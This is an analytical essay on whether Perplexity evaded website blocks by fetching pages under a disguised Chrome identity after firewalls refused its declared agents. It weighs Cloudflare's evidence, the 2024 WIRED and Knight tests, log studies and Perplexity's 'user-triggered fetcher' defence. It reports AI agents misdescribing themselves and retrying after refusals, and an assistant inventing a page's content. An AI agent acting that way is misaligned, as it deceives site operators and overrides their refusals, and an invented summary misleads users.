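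Browserbase wouldn't have chosen the page, and it probably wouldn't have known that the site had just refused Perplexity access. Only Perplexity would have known both facts. If hiring a contractor ended its responsibility, any company could get around a refusal by renting a browser for a few seconds. A site owner who wanted to block one AI service would have to block every browser rental company, including customers the owner had no objection to. So the company that wants the page should remain responsible for being honest about who is asking, even when another company's machine fetches it.

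The contractor is partly responsible too, because a customer can't easily identify itself through a browser that gives it no way to do so. Browserbase seems to accept the principle. Its *Billions of agents, one internet* says that "agents are going to need to self identify", on the condition that websites don't punish them indiscriminately for it. Browserbase also proposes that website owners should be able to notify and restrict the owners of badly behaved agents, which would require finding out which customer was behind a visit.

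Browserbase has since announced a partnership with Cloudflare under which it vouches for its customers' agents with a cryptographic signature, giving them what the announcement calls a "Browserbase Identity". A site can use this identity to tell that a visitor came through Browserbase, but a site that has refused Perplexity in particular would also need to know the customer's name.

### Later statements and the missing records

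Browserbase was the one outside company that could have confirmed or denied Perplexity's explanation. According to its *The Browser Blog*, Browserbase published a post on 5 August 2025, the day after the accusation, about agents that identify themselves. The post mentions Perplexity and Cloudflare but doesn't discuss the disputed requests or how much Perplexity used the service. Browserbase had good commercial reasons to stay out of the argument, since Perplexity was its customer and it was already discussing partnerships with anti-bot companies.

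Cloudflare responded to Perplexity's reply in a statement to Information Age, quoted in *Perplexity accused of stealth crawling websites*. Cloudflare said Perplexity was deflecting attention by "broadening the discussion to all AI agents" and that Perplexity's "admitted practices" undermined the right of content creators to control access to their work. As quoted, the statement doesn't mention Browserbase. The omission is disappointing because the Browserbase claim was the most specific one in Perplexity's reply, and Cloudflare could have answered it by checking whether the disputed addresses belonged to Browserbase.

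Cloudflare does not appear to have answered the claim since, and neither it nor Perplexity appears to have released request records. Browserbase does not appear to have commented on the disputed traffic either.

A small sample of requests would be enough to settle the question of volume. Cloudflare could pick 100 of the disputed requests at random and give Browserbase the time, IP address and page for each. Browserbase keeps logs of its customers' sessions, according to Dhami, so it could check whether it sent each request and for whom. If Perplexity's account is right, Browserbase should find nearly all of them in its logs, with only one or two under Perplexity's name. If Browserbase sent them all, mostly for Perplexity, then Cloudflare's count is roughly right and Perplexity's figure is badly wrong. If Browserbase sent hardly any, Perplexity's explanation fails, although Cloudflare would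 still have to show that the requests were Perplexity's.

That last step would require Perplexity's own records. The company should have logs of the pages it fetched for each question, including any it obtained through a supplier. These would show whether it tried another route after a site refused Perplexity-User. Its bills from Browserbase would provide a simple check on the 45,000 figure. If the companies still have their logs from the summer of 2025, an independent auditor could compare all these records without publishing users' questions or the names of Browserbase's other customers.

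## Tests and log studies by others

In June 2024, fourteen months before Cloudflare's accusation, two smaller tests also found that Perplexity read blocked pages through software posing as a browser. Researchers and companies have since measured how dozens of AI agents treat robots.txt, but most of their methods count only agents that identify themselves by name.

### Robb Knight's blocked post

In June 2024 Robb Knight, a developer who works on the website MacStories, used robots.txt to bar AI bots and set the web server to refuse any request carrying their names. He then published a post on his own site explaining how he had done it, and asked Perplexity what the post was about. Gruber (2024) quotes Knight as writing that Perplexity gave him "a perfect summary", with details it could not have guessed.

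Knight published the post after blocking PerplexityBot, so the bot could not have copied it earlier under its own name. In the server logs, the visitor identified itself as Google Chrome on Windows 10, and its IP address was not on Perplexity's published list. Knight concluded that Perplexity was using headless browsers, which run on a server without a visible window. MacStories confirmed that his blocking code worked and found that Perplexity was reaching MacStories' server without identifying itself as PerplexityBot.

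Werdmuller (2024), in *Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent*, guessed that Perplexity's bulk crawler used its proper name, and that Perplexity disguised its software only when fetching pages on demand, so that sites couldn't block it. He didn't think this excused Perplexity.

Knight's post was public, so the Chrome visit could have come from an ordinary reader. WIRED's test, published a few days later, made that very unlikely.

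### WIRED's investigation

Mehrotra and Marchman (2024), in *Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine*, describe creating a new website, watching its server logs and asking Perplexity to summarise the site. The site immediately received a visit from the IP address Knight had seen, which belonged to an Amazon server and was missing from Perplexity's list.

They then looked for that address in the records of Condé Nast, WIRED's owner. It had made at least 822 requests to the company's sites in three months. A senior engineer at Condé Nast called this a "massive undercount" because the company keeps only a fraction of its logs, and its engineers thought the true number was probably in the thousands. WIRED had disallowed Perplexity's crawler in robots.txt since earlier that year, and Perplexity said at the time that it respected the file. None of the addresses on Perplexity's published list had left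 an identifiable trace in WIRED's logs.

In another test, the reporters put a single sentence on a web page, "I am a reporter with WIRED", and asked Perplexity to summarise it. The logs showed no visit. Perplexity produced a story about a girl named Amelia who follows a trail of glowing mushrooms through a magical forest.

Perplexity did not visit the page in this one test, but that proves little about whether it obeys crawling restrictions, since nothing stopped it from reading the page. The story it invented was nothing like the real page, which makes it harder to believe that Perplexity was guessing when it gave Cloudflare the "exact content" of Cloudflare's test sites a year later.

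### Srinivas's reply, and how far 2024 matches 2025

Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, first told WIRED that its questions reflected "a deep and fundamental misunderstanding of how Perplexity and the Internet work". Mehrotra and Marchman noted that he did not dispute any specific finding. Within days, he said the activity came from third-party crawlers that Perplexity used. He did not commit to dropping the supplier or making it obey robots.txt.

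WIRED's test site was new, and a machine visited it as soon as the reporter asked about it. A purchased index of pages that someone else had collected earlier can't explain that visit, although the phrase "third-party crawler" might suggest one. If a supplier owned the machine, Perplexity must have sent it the page's address immediately.

The two episodes compare as follows:

| | June 2024 | August 2025 |
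|---|---|---|
| Name the visitor gave | Chrome on Windows 10 | Chrome 124 on a Mac |
| Addresses | One unlisted address at Amazon | Many unlisted addresses on changing networks |
| Earlier attempt under Perplexity's name | None reported | Yes, and the firewall refused it |
| Reported scale | At least 822 requests in three months, at one publisher | 3–6 million requests a day |
| Perplexity's explanation | A supplier's crawler | Mostly unrelated customers of Browserbase |

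The 2024 evidence and Cloudflare's show the same basic pattern. Someone asked Perplexity about a page that barred it, a visitor identifying itself as a browser fetched the page from an IP address Perplexity had not listed, and Perplexity described the page. The 2024 evidence is better in one way, because WIRED published the IP address and more than one party had seen it.

The third row shows the most interesting difference. Nobody in 2024 reported that Perplexity had first requested a page under its own name, so the disguised browser seems to have been its ordinary way of fetching pages for users. Corral and colleagues describe Perplexity using a declared agent first and switching to a disguised one after a refusal. If both accounts are right, Perplexity had become more open by 2025 with the sites that let it in, but not with those that didn't.

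Perplexity's explanations also differ. In 2024 Srinivas accepted that the supplier was working for Perplexity, while in 2025 the company said that nearly all the disputed traffic had nothing to do with it. Because of the earlier episode, Perplexity knew from June 2024 that publishers objected to a supplier fetching blocked pages for it under a browser's name. If Browserbase did the same job a year later, Perplexity could hardly say that it hadn't expected objections. The earlier episode doesn't prove the later accusation, though, since Perplexity may have changed suppliers or practices in between.

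### The August 2026 figures

The most widely reported recent numbers come from TollBit, which sells publishers tools for monitoring AI bots and charging them. In August 2026, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and You.com's Youbot had each read disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt named it. ChatGPT-User did so on the largest number of sites.

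TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), subtitled "The Bad Bots", covers the first half of 2026. According to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*, TollBit analysed identified AI bots from 40 vendors across 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, regardless of the operator's stated policy.

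For Perplexity, the published accounts give only the share of sites that disallow Perplexity-User (13% in Europe and 26% in North America), not a bypass rate. PPC Land (2026) warns against reading a low bypass count as good behaviour, because an agent has few rules to break if few sites have named it.

"Nearly half" is also a share of sites, not of requests. One disallowed fetch in six months would apparently be enough to count a site, so a busy agent will tend to look worse than a quiet one that makes disallowed fetches at the same rate. ChatGPT-User was about 16 times as active as Perplexity's agent in late 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

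PPC Land reports that OpenAI removed the language about obeying robots.txt from its ChatGPT-User documentation on 9 December 2025. TollBit's figures come from the six months after that change, so these visits did not break a promise by OpenAI.

TollBit found that bots ignored the robots.txt instructions of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of the median North American one. The gap may reflect TollBit's customer base more than a difference between the regions. TollBit's cofounder suggested that AI companies want text in more languages. Digiday also quotes a researcher who thought the mix of publishers in the sample could be responsible. Cloudflare and the security company DataDome did not find a matching gap in their own data on bot traffic volume, but neither was measuring whether bots obeyed robots.txt.

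### Experiments with robots.txt

For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues set the robots.txt rules themselves, whereas TollBit observed the rules its publishers already had. In early 2025, they tested four versions of the file on a busy site run by their university, each for two weeks. The first was nearly unrestricted and served as the baseline. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third allowed most bots into only one folder, and the fourth disallowed the whole site for most bots.

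They scored each bot from 0 to 1 by how much of its activity obeyed the rule. Under the waiting rule, the score is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. Under the one-folder rule, it is the share of requests for that folder or for robots.txt. When the whole site was off limits, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as obedient. Four of the results bear on this dispute:

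| Name given by the visitor | 30-second wait | One folder only | Whole site disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityBot | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT-User | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HeadlessChrome | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

PerplexityBot's score rose significantly when the researchers limited it to one folder, so it probably read and applied that rule. Under the complete ban, about four in five of its requests still went to forbidden pages, and its score did not differ significantly from the baseline.

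Oddly, PerplexityBot obeyed the partial rule but not the complete ban, and it may have been using an old copy of robots.txt. The one-folder version came just before the ban, so a crawler that hadn't rechecked the file would have kept visiting the folder it was previously allowed to read. If so, the violation was due to carelessness rather than defiance. Kim and colleagues found that, on other sites, fewer than 40% of AI search crawlers and assistants rechecked the file at least once a week.

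The ChatGPT-User scores are just as uneven. It fully obeyed the complete ban, but under the partial rule most of its requests went to pages outside the permitted folder. Calling an agent "compliant" based on one rule can therefore mislead.

For *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, presented in October 2025, Cui, Zha and colleagues tested whether AI services could report current information from five websites that disallow AI bots. The sites publish unique, constantly changing information, so a service that could report the current version must have had recent access to it. They found clear instances of such access for both ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot. They then tested ChatGPT-User on their own server and logged it fetching disallowed pages.

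The evidence against PerplexityBot is weaker, because the researchers did not report a matching server test for it. An up-to-date answer from Perplexity shows that something read the page recently, but that could have been PerplexityBot, Perplexity-User, an undeclared browser or another company's search engine.

The two studies disagree about whether Perplexity had promised that PerplexityBot would obey robots.txt. Kim and colleagues list the crawler as having no such commitment, while Cui and colleagues cite one in Perplexity's documentation. Cui and colleagues seem more likely to be right, since WIRED had reported the same commitment in 2024. They left out Perplexity-User because Perplexity openly says that this agent does not follow robots.txt.

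*ScrapeBench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent will decline to scrape a forbidden site when a user asks it to scrape. Across 1,626 websites that explicitly prohibit scraping, agents built on GPT, Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen almost never complied with the prohibition when given a plain request. Grok complied 11% of the time. When the request included the site's terms and robots.txt, compliance rose above 70% for GPT, Claude and Gemini, but Qwen complied only 2.9% of the time. So compliance can depend on what the user puts in the request as well as on the company's fetching software. *ScrapeBench* does not report these results for Perplexity.

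### What server logs miss

TollBit's counts and the university site's scores both depend on the user-agent string. They can show whether a declared agent obeys robots.txt, but not who operates an undeclared one.

Rankings that identify crawlers by their declared names can favor a company that does what Cloudflare alleged. Suppose an AI company's declared agent reads robots.txt, finds that the site disallows it and leaves, and the company then fetches the page with Chrome's user agent. The log would show a compliant agent and one more Chrome user. The company would therefore score better than ChatGPT-User, which ignores robots.txt but identifies itself.

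Of the roughly 762,000 visits that Kim and colleagues recorded, about 42% came from bots they could recognise by name. The rest were a mixture of people and software that didn't identify itself. HeadlessChrome, in the last row of the table above, is a partial exception because its user-agent string reveals automation. It obeyed almost nothing, but the name belongs to a free tool that anyone can use, so nobody can say which companies were responsible.

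Kim and colleagues looked for signs that someone else was using a bot's name. They checked whether a small share of the bot's traffic came from unexpected networks, and flagged 18 bots. PerplexityBot was not one of them, but the check works only for bots that send at least 90% of their traffic from one network.

Chen, Canini and colleagues used tagged web addresses to recognise requests from Grok, xAI's assistant. Name-based logs would have missed these requests because they carried the names of ordinary browsers on a Mac. Grok's software typically sent six requests for each question, and over the study its requests came from more than a thousand networks. In a sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting companies, so blocking data centres would not have stopped most of them. The researchers saw no request for robots.txt that they could attribute to xAI.

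This looks much like what Cloudflare said about Perplexity, except that Grok's software used browser names on sites that allowed it. The finding shows that an AI service can disguise its fetching in this way and that outsiders can detect it without Cloudflare's network, but it doesn't help establish what Perplexity did.

### What planted pages miss

Tagged addresses and planted pages can catch undeclared visitors because they don't rely on the visitor's name, but these tests cover very few sites. Chen, Canini and colleagues ran two sites, and Seiden and colleagues ran 20. A tester sees only the visits that reach those pages, so a planted page could show that Perplexity used disguised software but not whether Cloudflare's daily total or Perplexity's was correct.

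Fingerprinting might connect the tests with the log studies. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers sent AI web agents to trap websites that they had not visibly advertised. Because they knew which visits were their own, they could record what each agent looked like to a server. A large site could search its logs for the same features, though companies that rent the same browser software would still be hard to tell apart.

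### Whether anyone repeated Cloudflare's test

Nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of Cloudflare's test on Perplexity since August 2025. There is therefore no outside result on the central claim that Perplexity's software identifies itself as a browser and tries again after a firewall blocks it.

Seiden and colleagues ran the test most like Cloudflare's. They planted details in their 20 websites and, in March and April 2026, asked 22 chatbots, including Perplexity, about the sites. By tracing the details that appeared in the answers, they found that many chatbots used content collected by visitors that presented themselves as ordinary browsers, and that some rotated through many browser names.

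But the researchers' sites had been open to everyone for two months, so later answers could have come from stored copies. When the researchers disallowed bots, they used only robots.txt. They had no firewall rule blocking Perplexity's declared agents, so the software had no block to get around.

Chen, Canini and colleagues included Perplexity's consumer app in their tests in autumn 2026, but their robots.txt allowed every crawler. They studied refusals through other companies' APIs. Cui and colleagues' live-information test included Perplexity and sites that disallowed it, but the researchers didn't control those sites, so they couldn't see who visited. Reddit planted a post as evidence for a lawsuit, but it was testing whether Perplexity got Reddit's text through Google's search results.

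The lack of a repeat test is a little surprising, since one would take little effort. The best independent evidence of disguised visits on Perplexity's behalf is still the pair of tests from June 2024.

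## Perplexity's defence that fetching a page for a user is not crawling

*Agents or Bots*, Perplexity's reply to Cloudflare, denies that the disputed requests were Perplexity's own, but most of it defends the company's open practice of fetching web pages to answer users' questions. Perplexity argues that software doing this is more like a web browser than a crawler, so the rules for crawlers don't cover it.

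The company had used a shorter version of this defence in 2024, when a spokesperson told WIRED that a prompt containing a specific web address "doesn't trigger crawling behavior". The spokesperson said the effect was the same as if the user had opened the page, copied the article and pasted it into Perplexity. Alex Kozak, a technology policy consultant, quoted the statement in the Techdirt article *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* and suggested that the whole dispute might be about what counts as a crawler.

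### The argument in steps

Perplexity's post is a piece of polemic, but its reasoning comes to this:

1. Perplexity's assistant fetches a page only when a person has asked a question that needs it.
2. It fetches only the pages that the question needs, whereas a crawler visits millions of pages whether or not anyone has asked about them.
3. It uses the text immediately to write the answer, and doesn't store it or train AI models on it.
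4. The assistant therefore stands in for the user, as a browser or a human assistant would.
5. Rules for crawlers, including robots.txt, therefore don't apply to it.

Perplexity also cites a precedent. Google runs programs that it calls user-triggered fetchers, and these put the user's request ahead of robots.txt too.

The argument covers Perplexity-User but not PerplexityBot, which visits pages before anyone has asked about them. In *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants*, Montti reports the company's claim that its system doesn't store or index content ahead of time. That can't be true of Perplexity as a whole, because PerplexityBot visits pages to build an index.

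### What a question sets off

Perplexity-User's traffic follows a daily cycle, so most of it does seem to be prompted by people's questions. It is less clear what those people have asked for.

In the 2024 version of the defence, the user supplied an address and Perplexity read that page. In the 2025 version, the user asks for the latest reviews of a new restaurant without naming a website, and the assistant "goes to the relevant websites". Perplexity's software decides which sites are relevant and how many pages to read, so the comparison with copying and pasting an article no longer fits.

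Fetching pages for a user resembles running a search and opening the first five results. Each site gets one request, and it makes little difference to the servers whether a person or a program picked the page. But the comparison gets weaker as the number of pages grows. To produce a long research report, the software could read hundreds of pages in a few minutes, which nobody would do by hand. Perplexity says its agents fetch only what a user's request needs, but its software determines how much that is.

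Perplexity doesn't say in its post how many pages it fetches for a typical answer. Other companies' software can make several requests for one question. Grok's software typically sent six per question in tests by Chen, Canini and colleagues, and PPC Land reports that website operators have seen more than one OpenAI bot arrive for a single prompt.

### Storage and training

Outsiders can't use server logs to check Perplexity's claim that it doesn't store or train on the pages it fetches, because the logs only record what left the server. Chen, Canini and colleagues found in 2026 that AI services keep copies of pages they have fetched, but this doesn't show whether Perplexity did so in August 2025.

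If the claim is true, it should reassure publishers who worry that their articles will end up as training data. Harrison thinks Perplexity took this worry to be Cloudflare's main objection. But the claim does little to show that a visit wasn't a crawl. A site's robots.txt file covers which pages a visitor may access, and a program that read a whole website and then deleted everything would still have crawled it. Perplexity's own post lists link checking among the jobs of early bots, and a link checker doesn't need to keep the pages it tests.

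Google's exemption doesn't depend on storage either. Google's *Feedfetcher* describes a program that collects RSS and Atom feeds, the machine-readable lists of new items that blogs and news sites publish. It stores the feeds users request and refreshes them, usually no more than once an hour, without waiting for another request. One fetch serves every user who wants that feed, which saves the site bandwidth. If Perplexity really keeps nothing, a thousand people asking about the same article would cause a thousand fetches.

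### Whether fetching one page can be crawling

RFC 9309, the current robots.txt standard, states, "Crawlers are automated clients." Perplexity-User is an automated client in the sense that software decides to send the request and then sends it. If that sentence from the standard defines crawlers, Perplexity-User is one. But it may only describe them, just as "dogs are mammals" describes dogs without making every mammal a dog. In that case, the standard doesn't settle which automated clients are crawlers.

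The surrounding text suggests that crawlers visit pages in bulk. Koster cites search engines, which follow links to build an index, and says site owners may find it inconvenient if crawlers "visit the entirety of their URI space", meaning every address on the site. Kozak, who used to work on copyright policy at Google, concluded that the standard doesn't define "crawler" the way a lawyer would expect. He thought people had for decades used the word for software that accesses addresses in bulk and picks the next one by a programmed method.

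The older documents define robots more clearly. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, the original 1994 text, describes them as programs that "traverse many pages" by "recursively retrieving linked pages", which means fetching a page, then the pages it links to, and so on. A program that reads one page and stops does not fit this description.

Koster writes in *The Web Robots FAQ* that ordinary browsers aren't robots because a human operates them and they don't automatically retrieve the documents a page links to, apart from images. Perplexity-User meets the second condition if it reads a page without following its links. Whether it meets the first is debatable, because someone who asks Perplexity about a restaurant doesn't operate its fetching software the way someone typing an address operates a browser.

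The same problem has long arisen with Wget, a free program that downloads pages when a user types a command. According to GNU's *Robot Exclusion*, a page of the program's manual, when Wget downloads recursively, it fetches the page the user named, then gets robots.txt and obeys it before downloading more from the same server. The manual's reason is that recursive downloading can take large parts of a site without the user requesting each page.

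Wget's rule is sensible, and it supports part of Perplexity's defence. If a user pastes in an address, Perplexity can fetch that page without checking robots.txt, just as Wget would. But the software should follow robots.txt when a question leads it through dozens of pages on one site, even though a person asked the question. The restaurant example falls in between, since the software picks the pages but may read only one at each site, and I would not call that crawling in the traditional sense.

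O'Reilly's *Web Robots* defines robots more broadly, as software that automates "a series of web transactions without human interaction". Its examples include a program that checks stock market servers every few minutes. Under this definition, repetition matters more than the number of pages. An AI assistant that answered the same question for a user every morning might count as a robot, while one that answered it once would not.

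Even if Perplexity-User isn't a crawler, that only means RFC 9309 doesn't apply to it. A site owner can still name Perplexity-User in robots.txt and ask it to stay away, which makes the owner's wishes clear. Perplexity needs a further reason to put the user's wishes first.

### The case for the user

Perplexity's defenders think the user's wishes come first because the user could have opened the page anyway. In one of several comments Harrison collected, a defender asked why a language model visiting a site on their behalf should be "in a different legal category as my Firefox web browser". Another wanted Perplexity to visit public content when asked.

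A contributor to *Perplexity AI is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, cited the original meaning of "user agent" as software that retrieves and displays information on a user's behalf. Koster's FAQ uses the term in much the same way, for programs that perform networking tasks for a user. The contributor argued that a browser is one kind of user agent and an AI acting on a request is another, but also thought that crawlers should follow robots.txt and that websites had every right to block them.

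Where software runs is weak evidence of whom it serves. Perplexity-User runs on a company's servers, while a browser usually runs on the user's own computer. But people also run Firefox on rented machines they control remotely, and few would call it a robot for that reason.

Perplexity also warns of a "two-tiered internet", in which people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of their tools. Its example is someone who uses AI to research a medical condition and loses valuable information when a site blocks the assistant. Chen and colleagues found evidence of unequal treatment, with sites refusing requests under AI agents' names far more often than requests under Firefox's.

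The person researching a medical condition can usually still open the page in a browser, so the block is mostly an inconvenience. It matters more to people who depend on a tool to read. Google's user-triggered fetchers include Google Read Aloud, which fetches web pages and reads them out, and a site that blocked every such program would shut out some people who can't easily read a screen.

Perplexity's worry about gatekeepers also has some merit. After site owners complained, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified list and changed a ready-made blocking rule that many other customers use. One company's judgement can therefore affect an assistant's access to many sites at once. The worry hardly applies to the owners who complained, since they had already chosen to block Perplexity. Montti thought Perplexity had made "a strong case" that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic.

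Some defenders add that AI assistants are good for websites. Profound's *Agents are users* argues that people who click through from an AI conversation have already done their research and arrive ready to buy. Profound sells tools for tracking and attracting AI agents, so it benefits if website owners believe this. The argument also works better for shops than for newspapers. A shop earns money when a customer buys something, but a newspaper that relies on advertising needs people to read articles on its own site.

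### The case for the publisher

Publishers object that Perplexity uses their pages as a reader would but gives them less in return. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, describes the old arrangement with search engines as a "fair value exchange", in which sites let search engines copy their content in return for visitors, to whom the sites could show advertisements or sell subscriptions. One publisher quoted by Harrison said that when Perplexity reads an article to answer a question, the user is less likely ever to visit the site. Another pointed out that agents "won't see nor click any ads" and won't sign up to newsletters or buy the site's owner a coffee.

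Lost advertising can't be what makes a fetch a crawl, since many people use browsers that block advertisements and few would say those browsers should obey robots.txt. But someone with an ad blocker still visits the site, where they can see whose work they are reading, follow a link to another article and perhaps subscribe later. Someone who reads Perplexity's summary may see the publisher only as a name beside a citation.

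A browser maker has little to do with what its users read, but Perplexity chooses the sources and writes the answer from them. Harrison says it is building its entire business around AI access and summarisation. Perplexity acts for itself as well as for the user. A publisher that blocks it may be refusing to supply a competitor with material, and may still be happy for the same user to visit in Chrome.

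The scale of the traffic makes this worse for publishers but doesn't change what each request is. Perplexity-User's 20–25 million daily requests could all come from separate questions, and people using Chrome request far more pages than that. But a service that skips the advertisements for millions of people can take away a noticeable part of a publisher's income, while one reader who skips them costs it almost nothing.

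The publishers have good reason to complain, but their complaint is mostly about payment and competition, while robots.txt was created to keep crawlers from overloading fragile servers. Kozak notes that it now "arbitrates massive economic interests", and he was open to either extending the standard to AI agents or writing separate rules for them. Either seems better than arguing about whether a word from 1994 covers Perplexity-User.

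### What other companies' policies show

Companies that fetch pages for users have had to decide this question for themselves, and most have come down on Perplexity's side:

| Agent | Operator's policy on robots.txt | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's user-triggered fetchers | Generally ignore it | A user requested the fetch |
| Perplexity-User | Generally ignores it | A user requested the fetch |
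| ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" | A user initiated the action |
| Claude-User (Anthropic) | Follows it | Owners should have a choice |

Perplexity cites Google's policy as its precedent, and Google's wording is close to Perplexity's own. On its Feedfetcher page, Google says that the program behaves "as a direct agent of the human user, not as a robot". Montti objected that the two weren't comparable, because Google's fetchers did jobs such as reading text aloud and verifying site ownership. That objection is weaker now, because Google's current list includes a fetcher for NotebookLM, which reads pages users have chosen as sources for their projects, and Google-Agent, which navigates the web and carries out tasks on request.

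Google says that a fetcher, like Wget, typically makes a single request for a user, while a crawler automatically discovers and scans websites. In practice, Google uses the term "fetcher" more broadly. The NotebookLM fetcher fits the definition well because the user supplies each address, but Google-Agent fits it less well because it can move from page to page. Google employees helped write RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, so the company's reading of it deserves some attention, but Google benefits from a reading that exempts its own products.

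Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity likewise says its own agent, Perplexity-User, generally ignores robots.txt because a user requested the fetch. A site owner who reads the company's documentation will therefore know that a robots.txt rule is unlikely to keep the agent out.

OpenAI used to treat fetching a page for a user as subject to robots.txt. Corral and colleagues praised ChatGPT-User for stopping at both robots.txt and a block page, calling this "the appropriate response to website owner preferences". Perplexity's reply made it sound as if Cloudflare didn't understand how leading chatbots work, but Daring Fireball (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT, a leading chatbot, had complied.

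On 9 December 2025, OpenAI rewrote the documentation for its three web agents. According to PPC Land, the earlier version listed robots.txt tags for all three. The new version mentions only the tags for GPTBot, which collects training data, and OAI-SearchBot, which serves ChatGPT's search. For the third agent, ChatGPT-User, OpenAI now says, "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply."

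OpenAI's wording lets it follow robots.txt in some cases and not in others, without specifying which, though PPC Land takes it to mean that ChatGPT-User will ignore the file. OpenAI gives the same reason that Perplexity gave in August 2025. Cloudflare had held OpenAI up as a model of good behaviour, but OpenAI no longer promises to follow robots.txt, which was half of the behaviour Cloudflare praised.

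Anthropic has kept the stricter policy. It says its bots honour robots.txt, including Claude-User, the agent that visits websites when people ask Claude questions. If a site's owner disallows Claude-User, Claude can't retrieve the site's pages to answer a user's question. Anthropic also says its bots won't try to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out. Its page about these bots refers readers elsewhere for Claude-Agent, the browsers Anthropic hosts for Claude to complete tasks in, so the robots.txt promise may not cover them.

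Anthropic's policy shows that an assistant can serve users and still obey robots.txt, although some questions then go unanswered. The policy doesn't seem to have earned Anthropic much goodwill. In TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, 26% of North American sites disallowed Claude-User, the same share that disallowed Perplexity-User. In Europe, 9% disallowed Claude-User and 13% disallowed Perplexity-User.

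These policies reflect fairly well what AI companies will defend in public, but they are poor evidence of what website owners accept, because every company in the table could gain by reading more pages. Still, Perplexity's position on robots.txt was not eccentric in 2025 and is fairly ordinary now.

### Posing as Chrome

All four companies name their agents and publish the IP addresses those agents use, including the three that don't promise to obey robots.txt. TollBit (2026), which serves publishers and has little reason to favour Google, credits Google-Agent with more identification than most AI companies provide.

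Even if all five steps of Perplexity's argument are correct, and Perplexity-User is as free to ignore robots.txt as Chrome is, Perplexity can still fetch the page under its own name, and the argument gives it no reason to use another.

Perplexity's argument works better if agents identify themselves. The company wants websites to treat an assistant differently from a crawler, and it mocks Cloudflare for being unable to "tell a helpful digital assistant from a malicious scraper". A site can easily tell them apart when the assistant identifies itself as Perplexity-User, but has much more trouble when it identifies itself as Chrome.

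In its post, Perplexity mostly defends requests that carried its name. It complains that Cloudflare failed to understand that "20-25M user agent requests are not scrapers", but Cloudflare had listed those requests as declared. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising the other requests, which Perplexity denies were its own.

Software can have an innocent reason to resemble Chrome, since some websites send a reduced or broken page to programs they don't recognise. Google and OpenAI deal with this while still identifying their agents. Google-Agent's user-agent string includes both a Chrome version and the agent's name. OAI-SearchBot's string begins like Chrome 131 on a Mac, nearly identical to the string Cloudflare complained about, but adds "OAI-SearchBot/1.3" and a link to an explanation.

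### Returning after a network block

If robots.txt doesn't apply to user-requested fetches, a site owner who objects to them needs another way to refuse. Google offers one for its Feedfetcher program. On its Feedfetcher page, Google explains that the program ignores robots.txt, but that owners can stop it by sending an error message to anything calling itself Feedfetcher-Google.

Cloudflare says that after Perplexity met this kind of refusal, requests followed under Chrome's name. If software can ignore robots.txt because it is only a request, and then get around a block by changing its name, the site's owner cannot turn away one particular company. The owner could put the page behind a password, as Koster recommends for anything that needs real protection, but that would also shut out casual readers the owner wants to keep.

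Under RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, a crawler may access anything on a site that answers its request for robots.txt with an error code in the 400s, such as 403 Forbidden. A firewall that refused Perplexity's agents everything, including robots.txt, would therefore leave them with no robots.txt rules to follow. Anthropic warns site owners about a similar problem, saying that blocking its IP addresses stops its bots from reading the file and may not guarantee a lasting opt-out. But this permission covers only robots.txt rules. The firewall has still refused the page, and nothing in RFC 9309 suggests that a crawler may try again under another name.

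Perplexity compares its assistant to a human one. A human assistant who couldn't get into a building would normally come back and say so. Perplexity could likewise tell the user that the site blocks it and offer a link they can open if they choose.

### Whether users owe websites an account of their software

The best defence of Perplexity is that users don't have to tell websites what software they use, so software fetching a page for a user may present itself as an ordinary browser. Harrison quotes one commenter who says that when software retrieves a page for a user, "it's appropriate to use a UA string that looks like a browser client".

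This argument has considerable merit. Web convention has long been against sites treating browsers differently, and MDN's *User-Agent*, a standard reference for web developers, warns that serving different content to different browsers is usually a bad idea. Privacy is another consideration. WICG's *User-Agent Client Hints*, a draft specification with editors from Google, describes the user-agent string as a "passive fingerprinting surface", meaning that sites can use its details to help recognise a person. Browsers' own strings aren't strictly accurate either, and http.dev's *User-Agent* explains that most still begin with "Mozilla/5.0" for legacy reasons.

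Perplexity's case differs from that of someone who changes their browser's settings to say Chrome because a website refuses Firefox, which few people would blame them for. The main difference is that Perplexity's users usually haven't chosen what name the software sends. Perplexity or its supplier chooses it, and a person asking about a restaurant probably doesn't know there is a choice.

The privacy argument is also weak here. The name "Perplexity-User" identifies the company making the request but not the user who asked the question. Because the request comes from a server, it doesn't reveal the user's IP address or computer either. The user would lose almost no privacy if Perplexity identified itself, and would still have more than someone visiting in an ordinary browser.

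A right to keep quiet about one's software also doesn't include a right to misdescribe it. A privacy-minded service could send a short, uninformative user-agent string. The disputed requests instead specified Chrome 124 on a Mac, which would lead a site's operator to believe that the visitor was human. The old "Mozilla/5.0" prefix doesn't mislead anyone about this, because nearly every visitor sends it.

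The defence is stronger for Comet, Perplexity's browser, which seems to fetch pages from the user's computer. Its Chrome user-agent string is close to the truth because Perplexity built it on Chromium, and the user has chosen the browser and can watch it work. Educated Guesswork observes that such a browser lets people use AI on a site "whether the site wants them to or not". Amazon objects to this use of its site and is suing Perplexity over Comet.

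## How AI agents declare and prove their identity since the dispute

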